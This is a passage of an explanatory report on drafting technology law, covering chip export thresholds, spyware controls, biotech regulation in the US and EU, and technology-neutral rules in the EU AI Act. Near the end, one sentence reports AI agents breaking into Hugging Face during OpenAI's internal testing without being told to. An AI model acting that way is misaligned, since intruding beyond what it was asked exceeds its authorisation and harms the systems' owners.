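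All these limits applied to exporting chips, but a Chinese company could rent them abroad instead. The bureau had decided in January 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From November 2023 a seller needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains, but the same company could still use such chips in somebody else's data centre. The bureau knew this when it issued its 2023 rule, which mentioned Chinese companies using data centres outside China and asked for comments on what to do.

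The bureau's response, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force three years later, on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule measures a cluster instead of a single machine, but it sets another fixed threshold, and Morrison Foerster already advises clients to comment on its level.

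### Signatures and spyware

Two laws from the same fields went wrong because of their wording rather than their numbers. In 1995 Utah passed the first statute on digital signatures. It gave an electronic signature the same legal force as an ink one if the signer used public-key cryptography, in which one key creates the signature and a matching public key lets anyone check it. A certification authority licensed by the state had to vouch for the signer's identity. The technique worked, and websites came to depend on it to prove their identity. But few people obtained certificates to sign contracts, and Utah repealed the law in 2006.

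By then the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 had given electronic signatures legal force. It defines an electronic signature as "an electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts with the intent to sign, which covers a typed name or a click on "I agree". The Act also stops states from favouring a particular technology. Utah's law would have made signatures much harder to forge, but E-SIGN lets the people making a contract decide how secure their signatures should be, and most have chosen convenience over security.

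The Wassenaar countries had the opposite difficulty in 2013, when they added "intrusion software" to their control list to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined it as software that evades a computer's defences and either extracts data or modifies a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to tools for creating or delivering such software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

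Almost any code that exploits a security flaw changes a program's execution path. Researchers write such code to prove that a flaw exists and send it to the software's maker, often in another country, to get the flaw fixed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adopting the control in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw. The bureau withdrew its proposal. That autumn, HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

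In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The 2013 text had described how the controlled software works, which is much the same for attackers and defenders. The new exemption depends instead on why someone is sharing the information. A spyware company would find the exemption hard to exploit, because it does not want to tell a phone's maker about the flaw its product relies on. US rules adopting the revised control took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Rules on AI models that find software flaws could have the same problem as the 2013 text, since defenders also use that ability, as Google did with Big Sleep.

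### From machine speed to training compute

The thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 measure total training compute rather than speed, although they appear to descend from the MTOPS limit. Training compute equals a chip's speed multiplied by the number of chips and the time they run. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000, which, divided by 16 bits, gives 750,000 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a data centre would need about 154 days to perform the 10^25 operations in the AI Act and more than four years to perform the 10^26 in SB 53. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

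Because of this difference, a training threshold shouldn't cover millions of ordinary products for a long time. Apple crossed the old 2,000-MTOPS export limit simply by selling a better home computer, but crossing 10^26 operations requires someone to pay for a very large amount of calculation. The threshold can still catch more and more routine commercial models as computing becomes cheaper.

The encryption limit is the closer parallel for the opposite error, in which rules miss capabilities that systems have. Breaking a 40-bit key once took a national agency's budget and later cost $584, though the key length had not changed. If developers learn to produce the same dangerous ability with less training, a fixed threshold will miss models it would once have covered. Developers can also aim just below a published limit, as Nvidia did, whether the limit is on speed or on total computation.

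The MTOPS record is most relevant to the decision to raise a threshold. Officials raised the MTOPS limit whenever fast computers became common, which made sense for an export control because refusing to sell a machine achieves little if the buyer can get one elsewhere. The same reasoning does not apply to a safety law, because a model that helps people make weapons is no less dangerous when dozens of companies can train it than when only one could. A legislature that raises its threshold just because many developers have crossed it may exempt the models it was worried about.

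## What does biotechnology law show?

A training-compute threshold depends on how a developer made a model, because that is easier to establish than what the model can do. Biotechnology regulators have faced a similar choice since the 1970s. They can regulate an organism because of the process that produced it, such as moving a gene between species, or because of the traits of the product, such as being poisonous or spreading as a weed. Europe chose to regulate the process. The United States officially chose the product, but its agriculture department ended up with a test that depends on the process.

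### Bacteria that might escape

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the plan aside. In July 1974 Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists to postpone several kinds of experiment. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger.

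The danger had to be estimated because nobody had seen a recombinant bacterium make anyone ill. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the Asilomar conclusions into guidelines. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of laboratory containment and required weakened strains of *E. coli* for the riskier ones. They banned six kinds of experiment, including any release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

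Evidence soon suggested that these precautions were excessive. Volunteers had already swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it had disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious inside the bacteria than in the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

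The ability of recombinant bacteria to cause an epidemic was imagined, and NIH removed most of the rules about it within a few years. It could do so because the guidelines were conditions of research grants, and its director could amend them after taking advice and publishing the change. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. If it had passed one that fixed the containment levels, each relaxation might have needed another act. The guidelines also let researchers do experiments, under strict containment, that could show the rules were wrong, and those researchers badly wanted to know the answer.

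The main reason for caution about this success is that the scientists had an interest in the result. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists who wanted looser rules shaped the consensus and stretched evidence about K-12 to cover other organisms. No epidemic followed, so relaxing the rules looks right in hindsight, but evidence about K-12 alone could not have shown that it was. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make weapons with the same techniques, and conditions on American research grants could not have applied to it.

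### Plant pests in American law

In 1986 the White House published a Coordinated Framework for biotechnology, on the premise that existing laws on food, pesticides and plants were adequate because the risk came from the product rather than the method used to make it. The framework divided oversight among three agencies. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the agriculture department, was responsible for crops. Its powers then came from laws on plant pests, quarantine and weeds.

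According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), APHIS used those powers from 1987 to treat a genetically engineered plant as a plant pest if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. Most engineered plants met this test because developers usually made them with *Agrobacterium*, a plant pest that lives in soil and causes tumours by inserting some of its own DNA into plants. Developers removed the tumour genes and used the bacterium to insert other genes.

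A crop made this way is no more likely to attack other plants than one made without the bacterium. The test controlled engineered crops in general only because of how laboratories happened to operate in 1987, much as the American definition of an autodialer depended on how telemarketers chose their numbers. Developers could avoid the test by shooting DNA into plant cells on tiny metal particles. In 2011 APHIS confirmed that it had no authority over a Kentucky bluegrass that Scotts, a lawn-care company, had engineered in this way to survive a weedkiller. The grass spreads readily, and its new trait would make it harder to kill.

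Gene editing made the gap much larger. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) dates editing tools such as CRISPR to 2012. These tools cut DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often loses a few letters when it repairs the cut. Yinong Yang, a plant scientist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR to disable one of the six genes that make white mushrooms turn brown. In April 2016 APHIS told Yang that the mushroom did not need the agency's approval, because it contained no plant-pest DNA.

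The mushroom was probably harmless, but the agency's letter did not establish that. Yang had used a procedure called "Am I Regulated?", in which a developer describes an organism and asks whether the rule applies. APHIS received 168 of these inquiries between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. It has since clarified in its guide that the procedure involves no risk assessment. An engineered weed would have received the same answer as the mushroom if its developer had avoided using plant pests.

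In 2017 APHIS said its own definition of an engineered organism was both too broad and too narrow, and warned that harmful plants might escape regulation entirely. Its separate rules on weeds could not solve this problem, because they list whole species or other botanical groups. They would cover a crop that engineering had turned into a weed only if APHIS also listed the ordinary version.

Changing the rule took 16 years. APHIS received more than 88,000 comments on a 2008 proposal, which it withdrew in 2015. It withdrew another in 2017, after ten months. In May 2020 it adopted a rule, known as SECURE, based on the new trait and how it worked instead of on the use of a plant pest. The rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, along with combinations of plant, trait and mechanism that APHIS had already found to pose no plant-pest risk. According to the Congressional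 Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the agency no longer had to assess the risk of every new engineered variety. Developers had obtained exemptions for at least 99 plants by late 2024.

On 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato struck down the whole rule because APHIS had left parts of it unexplained. He did not hold that product-based regulation was unlawful. For more than a decade, APHIS had said that it should consider whether an engineered plant might become a weed, but the final rule dropped the idea without addressing the agency's earlier reasons. The rule also exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, on the assumption that such breeding is acceptably safe. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in the agency's files had called that assumption scientifically unjustified, and APHIS never mentioned the conflict. The judge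 accepted the exemption for traits already reviewed because APHIS had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained why it disagreed.

The judgment restored the 1987 test, which has the same gap the judge criticised APHIS for ignoring. The 99 plants keep their status, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, and the agency reopened its older procedures between January and March 2025. It received 69 "Am I Regulated?" inquiries that fiscal year. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation as Agricultural Biologicals Policy Continues* (2026) reports that the department asked the public for ideas on a replacement in May 2026. Morrison Foerster's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* (2026) suggests that the department's questions may point towards ending the distinction between engineered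 and conventional organisms.

### Europe's exemption for older methods

The EU's Directive 2001/18 defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. An organism that meets the definition needs a risk assessment and official approval before anyone can plant or sell it. Taken literally, the definition also covers mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, grow them, and keep any useful mutants. Breeders had done this for most of the twentieth century, and used gamma rays to produce Golden Promise, a barley once popular for making whisky. An annex to the directive therefore exempts mutagenesis.

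The annex doesn't specify which kinds of mutagenesis it covers. Gene editing also produces mutations, so a French farmers' union and several other groups asked the courts whether the exemption applied to it. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice suggested in January 2018 that it largely did, but in July the Court ruled that it did not (case C-528/16). The Court relied on a recital under which the directive should not apply to techniques with a long safety record. Methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 had no such record, so plants made with them needed full approval.

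This was a reasonable and cautious reading of the directive. It gave a word from 2001 roughly the meaning legislators could have had in mind, as an American appeals court would later do with "telephone call". But the results were odd. A breeder who used radiation, which scatters many unknown mutations through a plant, could sell the surviving plants without a GMO assessment, while an editor who made a single known change needed one.

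The ruling was also hard to enforce. The recitals to the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) note that no laboratory can tell an edited plant from a natural or conventionally bred one if their DNA is identical. Inspectors would have to rely on paperwork, even for imports from countries that do not require any.

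Legislators adopted that regulation on 17 June 2026 to replace the Court's answer for plants. It puts edited plants in category 1 or category 2. Category 1 plants escape the GMO rules once authorities have verified that conventional breeding could have produced them. Category 2 plants still need approval, though with some adapted procedures. To reach category 1, a plant must satisfy several limits:

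- each inserted or substituted stretch has no more than 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), unless it comes from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the species itself and others it can be crossed with
- no more than three of the small targeted changes fall within any one protein-coding sequence
- the plant has no more than 20 changes in total for each basic set of chromosomes

Deletions can be of any length. The last limit allows three times as many changes in bread wheat, which has six sets of chromosomes, as in barley, which has two.

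These numbers measure how closely a plant resembles the products of ordinary breeding, and they are only loosely related to danger. Changing one nucleotide can make a crop tolerate a herbicide. The regulation therefore excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide from category 1, whatever the size of the change. According to its recitals, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". But a conventionally bred crop with the same trait is still outside the GMO rules, so a crop's legal treatment still depends partly on how it was bred.

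Like the American rule, the regulation is also based on the assumption that conventional breeding is an acceptable standard of safety. That assumption may well be right, but verifying category 1 status involves no risk assessment that could test it. The limits will be easier to correct than the directive was, because the European Commission can adapt them to new scientific knowledge without another law.

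According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the Court's ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules. The new rules cover only plants. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that the EU still has no separate route for edited farm animals or microorganisms. Fungi are also excluded, so Yang's mushroom would need full GMO approval in Europe even after 2028.

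### One mutation, three methods

Barley resists powdery mildew, a fungal disease, if a gene called MLO does not work. Breeders produced such barley with X-rays in the 1940s and later found barley with the same trait growing in Ethiopia. A breeder could try to remove the same ten nucleotides from this gene by radiation, gene editing or gene transfer. Radiation might remove them by chance, but the breeder would have to search through thousands of seedlings. Editing would remove them deliberately, with tools that leave nothing behind. In gene transfer, *Agrobacterium* would carry in a copy of the gene from a barley plant that already lacks the ten nucleotides, and the copy would replace the original. This example assumes a clean replacement, although that is difficult and gene transfer usually leaves extra DNA behind.

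| Method | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | US agriculture department, 2020–2024 | US agriculture department since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Not regulated | Not regulated |
| Editing | Full GMO approval | Category 1 after verification | Exempt | Not regulated if no plant pest was used |
| Gene transfer | Full GMO approval | Category 1 after verification | Exempt | Regulated, because *Agrobacterium* is a plant pest |

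All three plants have the same DNA and would behave identically in a field. Only the American rule of 2020, which the court struck down, exempted all three from regulation. If the transfer had left some bacterial DNA in the plant, the plant would remain subject to Europe's full GMO rules after 2028, because such DNA comes from outside the breeders' gene pool.

The entries in the last column follow the wording of the rule, but practice does not always match it. Developers often use *Agrobacterium* to deliver editing tools and then breed its DNA out of the plants. APHIS has generally treated the resulting plants as unregulated, so it seems to be judging the product more than the process.

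### Naming pathogens or describing their abilities

The United States regulates dangerous microbes by name, from a list, rather than by the process used to make them or, strictly speaking, by their properties. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded the next year with controls on the transfer of listed "select agents", and extended them to possession in 2002. Laboratories that hold a listed organism or toxin must register, secure it and have their staff vetted, and people who break the rules can go to prison.

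Biotechnology law lists dangerous organisms by name, using the name as a proxy for the ability to cause mass harm. This proxy can restrict harmless organisms and miss dangerous ones. The anthrax bacterium is listed, but some strains are too weak to cause disease, so officials have had to exempt them one at a time. Missing a dangerous organism is the more worrying error. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus, and the modified virus killed even many vaccinated mice. Its name gave no sign of this new danger. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, an unlisted relative of the listed smallpox virus, from DNA fragments they had ordered for about $100,000.

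Regulations could instead list dangerous functions, such as spreading through the air or defeating a vaccine. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, examined whether regulators could apply such a list by predicting an organism's functions from its DNA. Its report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, concluded that nobody could do so with the certainty a regulation requires, then or in the foreseeable future. Whether a microbe causes disease depends on many genes acting together, on its environment and on its host. Prediction has improved since 2010, but a microbe's DNA still contains no information about the person it infects.

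The year before, a researcher in Chicago had died of plague after working with a strain that officials had exempted because they considered it too weak to be dangerous. The strain could not take up iron properly, but the researcher had an undiagnosed disorder that causes iron to build up in the body, which probably compensated for the defect. The danger of a strain can depend on its host, and a test on healthy animals would have found this one safe. Developers who test AI models for dangerous abilities face a similar difficulty.

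The committee proposed a more modest use of DNA sequences. Software could compare an unfamiliar genome with those of the listed organisms and determine whether to classify it as one of them. This would help with viruses built or altered in a laboratory, and it would give researchers a clear legal boundary, which matters when crossing it is a crime. The method would still miss a dangerous organism unlike anything on the list.

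In 2012 the government combined the two approaches for research that it funds or carries out. It told the responsible federal agencies to review any project that involved one of 15 named agents and could be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as making a vaccine less effective. Reviewers could judge effects case by case, so they did not have to predict them from a sequence. But the policy would not have covered a repeat of the Australian experiment, whatever its expected effects, because mousepox was not one of the 15 agents.

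### The case for regulating the process

Process-based law is easier to defend than the barley example suggests. One argument for it is that regulators know least about new methods. The same 2002 study that questioned the safety of conventional breeding found that genetic engineering presents no new categories of risk, yet it called the use of engineering "both a useful and justifiable regulatory trigger" because nobody can tell which engineered plants are harmless without at least an initial look. The EU's Court of Justice added that new techniques let developers produce altered varieties much faster and in much greater numbers than random mutation did. On this view, the process is a proxy for lack of experience. Regulators should stop using that proxy as experience accumulates, as happened under the NIH guidelines, and it is hard to defend for a method whose products people have grown safely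 for decades.

Traceability is a stronger argument, because some harms depend on how a crop was made and not on what it is like. In 2006 traces of LibertyLink, an unapproved engineered rice, turned up in American supplies. American regulators judged it safe, but Japan and the EU restricted imports, prices fell, and the developer, Bayer, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million. The rice would have passed under a product-based rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted similar harm as grounds for the case against the 2020 rule. Farmers who grow non-engineered crops said they would have to pay more for seed and keep out pollen from their neighbours' fields.

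Defenders also argue that people are entitled to refuse a technology for reasons other than safety. Opponents of labelling reply that inspectors cannot check how plants were made if their DNA is identical. That is true of tests on the plants, but shoppers already accept labels such as "free-range", which depend on records and farm visits because examining the egg cannot verify them. If a law's purpose includes letting people choose, the process itself is what they want to know about, rather than a proxy for something else.

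No experiment can settle that argument the way feeding bacteria to mice settled the dispute over K-12, which helps explain why crop law has been much slower to change. The new European regulation is a compromise between the two positions. It requires labels on category 1 seed, lists the plants in a public database and bans them from organic farming, but food made from them needs no special label. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and breeders. From July 2028, shoppers who want to avoid edited plants will have to buy organic food or trust a private label.

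## Does technology-neutral drafting solve the problem?

Europe's crop rules depend on how breeders altered a plant, and America's autodialer rule depends on how a machine picked its numbers. Lawyers often advise legislators to avoid the problems of tying rules to technical methods by writing technology-neutral rules, which define what they cover by its effect, use or harm. Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, calls technology neutrality a popular slogan in Brussels. It appears in the European Commission's guidelines on lawmaking and in the EU's main laws on online platforms and data protection.

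### What neutrality is for

A law that describes an effect shouldn't need amending each time engineers find a new way to produce it. It also treats companies the same whichever technique they use, and gives similar protection to people who suffer similar harms. But Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that supporters of neutrality use the word in different senses.

As Craig explains in *Technological Neutrality*, Koops (2006) had already sorted these senses into three groups in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*. Some concern a rule's purpose: the law should govern what people do with a technology, and what is illegal offline should be illegal online. Others concern a rule's consequences, such as whether it favours one technique or holds back new ones. The rest concern drafting: statutes should last, technical detail should go into instruments that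 are easier to change, and people should be able to understand the law they have to obey.

Treating technologies identically can conflict with protecting people equally. A law that applies the same rules to human and automated callers may protect people much less from automated callers, which can ring thousands of numbers an hour. To give equal protection, the law would have to treat automated callers differently.

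Judges who agree that a law should be neutral can also disagree about what neutrality requires. In Robertson v. Thomson (2006), Canada's Supreme Court considered whether a newspaper could put freelance writers' articles into an electronic database without their permission. The Copyright Act covers reproduction "in any material form whatever", and all nine judges accepted that the law should be neutral between media, but the neutral wording still left them to decide which older thing the database resembled. Four thought the database was like a stack of old newspapers on a library shelf, so the publisher was only reproducing its own paper. The other five thought the newspaper had disappeared into the database, leaving separate articles whose copyright belonged to the writers.

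Koops treats this uncertainty as a trade-off for wording that lasts. Koops proposes that legislators compromise by combining abstract rules with concrete ones and evaluating them periodically.

### Assumptions behind neutral words

Reed (2007), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, examined four EU directives from 1995 to 2000 and found that they had largely achieved technological neutrality. But the directives aged badly because their drafters had based them on how organisations used computers at the time, or were expected to use them.

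The 1996 directive on databases protects anyone who makes a substantial investment in "obtaining, verification or presentation" of a database's contents. The British Horseracing Board spent heavily on its racing data, and the bookmaker William Hill used some of it without permission. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count as money spent on obtaining it. The Board had created most of its data, so it lost. The drafters had pictured companies that gather other people's facts, and the directive left most databases of data created by their makers unprotected. This gap did not come from the technology, since the same rule would apply to a card index.

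The electronic money directive of 2000 went wrong in a similar way. It defined electronic money as value "stored on an electronic device", because its drafters expected people to carry chip cards in place of coins, but PayPal kept its customers' balances in its own accounts. The data protection directive of 1995 still reflected the 1970s, when an organisation usually had one computer, which only a few technical staff could use. It required organisations to tell the authorities what personal data they held and why. By 2007 any lecturer could keep a file on students without telling the university, so Reed thought it almost certain that every large organisation was breaking the law.

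Michael Birnhack, a law professor, found a similar problem in data protection law. His remedy, proposed in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* (2012), is for lawyers to work backwards from a statute's text to the assumptions about technology behind it. This is easier once those assumptions are out of date.

Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, attacks the American Copyright Act, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out Greenberg's four objections:

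- Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new invention.
- The edges of a neutral rule are unclear, and they stay unclear because Congress assumes the rule needs no updating.
- Results depend on how judges look at a technology. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs.
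- Equal treatment tends to favour established businesses, since the rules grew up around them.

Greenberg would replace the neutral right with a list of covered technologies. An agency would decide whether a new technology was equivalent to a listed one, and if it was not, the company could usually keep using it for a fee. Linford accepts most of the criticism but replies that a list would create many unclear boundaries instead of one and tie the law even more closely to today's machines. The autodialer cases support this reply. But Linford likes the fee, and thinks courts could order one instead of banning a useful technology or letting its owner pay nothing.

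Paul Ohm raised a different objection in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), arguing that it can be useful for a law to go out of date. If a statute only lets the police tap telephones, they have to ask the legislature for power to read email, and the legislature has to debate it. If the statute covers every kind of communication, their power extends to each new kind without another vote.

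Ohm's argument works best for powers that should lapse unless legislators renew them. It works less well for rules that protect people from companies, because people like Noah Duguid, who sued Facebook over unwanted texts, have no protection while they wait for a new law. Outdated laws also don't always get reformed, as the 180-day rule on email shows.

### Is technology the right thing to regulate?

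In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses questions the premise, shared by both sides, that technology is a good target for regulation. Bennett Moses argues that the usual reasons for regulating, such as injury or unfair dealing, also arise without it. New technology matters to lawyers because it makes new conduct possible, and existing rules may not fit that conduct. On this view, legislators should look for the rules that no longer work properly after a technological change. Some will cover too much or too little, some will be unclear, and some will no longer serve a purpose.

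This approach would have helped with companion chatbots, where the useful question was which protections for children and vulnerable people had stopped working. It doesn't rule out a statute on AI, however. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further and concludes that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. But if one technology undermines many rules at once, it may be sensible to fix them together in one statute, although that statute would then need to define AI.

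### The AI Act's two approaches

Most of the definition of an AI system in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act excludes very little. The system must be machine-based and operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never adapts can still qualify. It must also have explicit or implicit objectives and produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment, as most useful software does. The most important requirement is that the system "infers" from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

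Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, calls the definition future-proof and, "quite surprisingly, technology neutral". That fairly describes the article itself, but techniques have returned in the material around it. Recital 12 gives machine learning and approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge as examples of techniques that make inference possible. These were the first two entries on the 2021 list; the third, which covered statistical, search and optimisation methods, was dropped. Whether a recruiting tool that uses simple statistics counts as AI now depends on what "infers" means, and in guidelines published in February 2025 the European Commission tries to settle such cases partly by discussing particular methods. The adopted definition is also less flexible, because changing it takes a new law, whereas the 2021 draft would have let the Commission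 update its list.

The chapter on general-purpose models is not technology-neutral. It singles out one kind of AI and uses training compute to decide which models face the heaviest duties. Its definition also mentions, as an example, self-supervision, a technique in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, such as hidden words in a sentence. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed the two levels of duties, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology.

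*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) concludes that this departure from neutrality made the Act more future-proof. The study compares how EU institutions, industry and civil society used the ideas of neutrality and future-proofing in nine policy documents, including the final Act. It also assesses the Act's scope, its ability to anticipate risk, and its arrangements for enforcement and amendment.

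Ojanen finds that the neutral definition and the technology-specific chapter both helped with the Act's scope. Without the chapter, the Act would have been badly out of date. Neutrality did less to help the Act anticipate risks. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and standards bodies heavily influenced by industry turn the Act's general requirements into technical detail. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas already on it, so it probably could not add companion chatbots, which fit none of them.

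The documents also show people using neutrality to argue for what they already wanted. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the definition of AI violated neutrality because it was not limited to machine learning systems that nobody can interpret. As Ojanen notes, that limit would have made the definition less neutral.

The study is better evidence of how people argued about the Act than of how well the Act will last. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and Ojanen accepts that the Act's durability is so far only potential. The study also treats wider scope as a sign of durability, which favours its conclusion because a chapter on a new class of models is bound to widen a law's scope. It compares the Act with a draft that left such models out, but a neutral duty on anyone who supplies software without a fixed purpose might have covered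 them too. The chapter exists largely because ChatGPT appeared while legislators could still change the text, which supports Ohm's case for making legislators revisit the law more than it supports any style of drafting.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, think the Act may become outdated sooner because of how it treats models. They wrote the paper for CERRE, with support from members that include Amazon and Microsoft, though CERRE states that these companies bear no responsibility for it. They mainly object that the Act assumes one company develops a model, a second builds it into a system, and a third uses the system. In practice, developers train models on other models' outputs, a single product may combine several models, and platforms such as Hugging Face, which the Act barely considers, distribute models to everyone.

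Suppose a travel company's chatbot, built on a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk class, gives a customer dangerous advice. The model's developer has no duty to monitor it after release, and the Act does not require the companies to tell each other about the incident, so other businesses that use the same model may never learn of the fault.

Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality", under which the law would not favour one way of dividing the work among companies. One company could still carry the main responsibility before a product's release, but afterwards every company involved would have to share what the others need to deal with incidents. Each company may wait for another to act, so the proposal depends on clear guidance about who must send what to whom. The paper also calls for this guidance.

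The two assessments can both be right, because Ojanen compares the chapter with having no rule for general-purpose models, while Meyers and colleagues compare it with the market of 2025. The chapter may have closed the gap in the 2021 draft and still have written into law the way companies were selling models in 2023, much as the electronic money directive did with chip cards.

### Regulating uses instead of models

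Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation. A hiring tool and a credit-scoring tool raise similar worries about fairness and explanation because both help to make decisions about people, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model might write a children's story, a contract or a computer program, each with its own risks. These uses share only technical facts about the model, such as its size. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to cover many uses without addressing any of them in depth.

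A technology-neutral definition of AI does not solve the problem, because the duties attached to it may still fit only one kind of AI. New Mexico's House Bill 60 defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit score calculated from income and past debts, but nobody can list such factors for a paragraph written by a model that learned from much of the internet. New York's bill A6453-B had the opposite problem. Its definition refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, but its provisions on stolen model weights are clearly aimed at generative AI.

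Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should target uses and their effects, rely on technical proxies sparingly, and consider the whole path from a model to a harm, including safeguards outside the AI system. This is persuasive for hiring or legal advice, where someone has chosen what the system is used for, but less so for the attack on Hugging Face, because that happened during internal testing and nobody had told the agents to break in. A law against computer intrusion could apply afterwards, but before the attack a regulator could only have set rules for the models or for how OpenAI tested them.

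### Leaving it to general law

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, January 2026) argues that new statutes are mostly unnecessary. It claims that negligence, product liability, fraud and defamation already cover most of what people fear from AI, because they depend on wrongful conduct and not on the tool used.

Defamation is the best example. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No person composed that statement, but defamation law has never required that. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a telephone directory that had misprinted a car repairer's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A publisher can be liable for a careless error whether a person or a machine introduced it. On this reasoning, an AI developer can be liable for a carelessly designed model, or for leaving a false statement in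 place after someone reports it.

Dickinson concedes that some cases are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and crashes, it may be impossible to find the mistake that caused the crash. Courts could presume that the company was careless unless it proves otherwise, hold it liable without fault, or leave the loss to insurance. Dickinson does not insist on one answer, which is consistent with the view that judges should decide case by case.

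The other half of the argument is that special statutes age badly and favour large companies. In 1901 Minnesota required lift operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. More recently Mississippi ordered social networks to verify their users' ages, and the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this view some support, though the suit depended on voluntary disclosure. General law usually acts after an injury, once someone knows about it and can prove who was at fault, and it rarely requires companies to report near misses. It can also be slow, as when 24 years passed before a court corrected the rule on old emails.

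### What each side would have to show

The durability of neutral laws is not enough to show that neutral drafting works. The American definition of a telecommunications service has lasted since 1996, but it left the status of broadband in dispute for two decades. A fair test would compare neutral and specific laws of similar age, count how often legislators had to amend them, and check whether the results were ones the legislators would have accepted. The four directives Reed studied all misfired to some degree within about twelve years. That is evidence that neutrality is not a complete solution, but the study had no comparison group of technology-specific laws, which might have done worse.

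Ohm's side would have to show that legislatures revisit and improve outdated laws. Congress's record on telecommunications counts against this, although Utah did repeal its digital signature law. To defend the AI Act's special chapter, Ojanen would need evidence that its duties still suit the models and companies of, say, 2030. Meyers and colleagues would need to show that companies reliably pass on warnings when they all share the duty.

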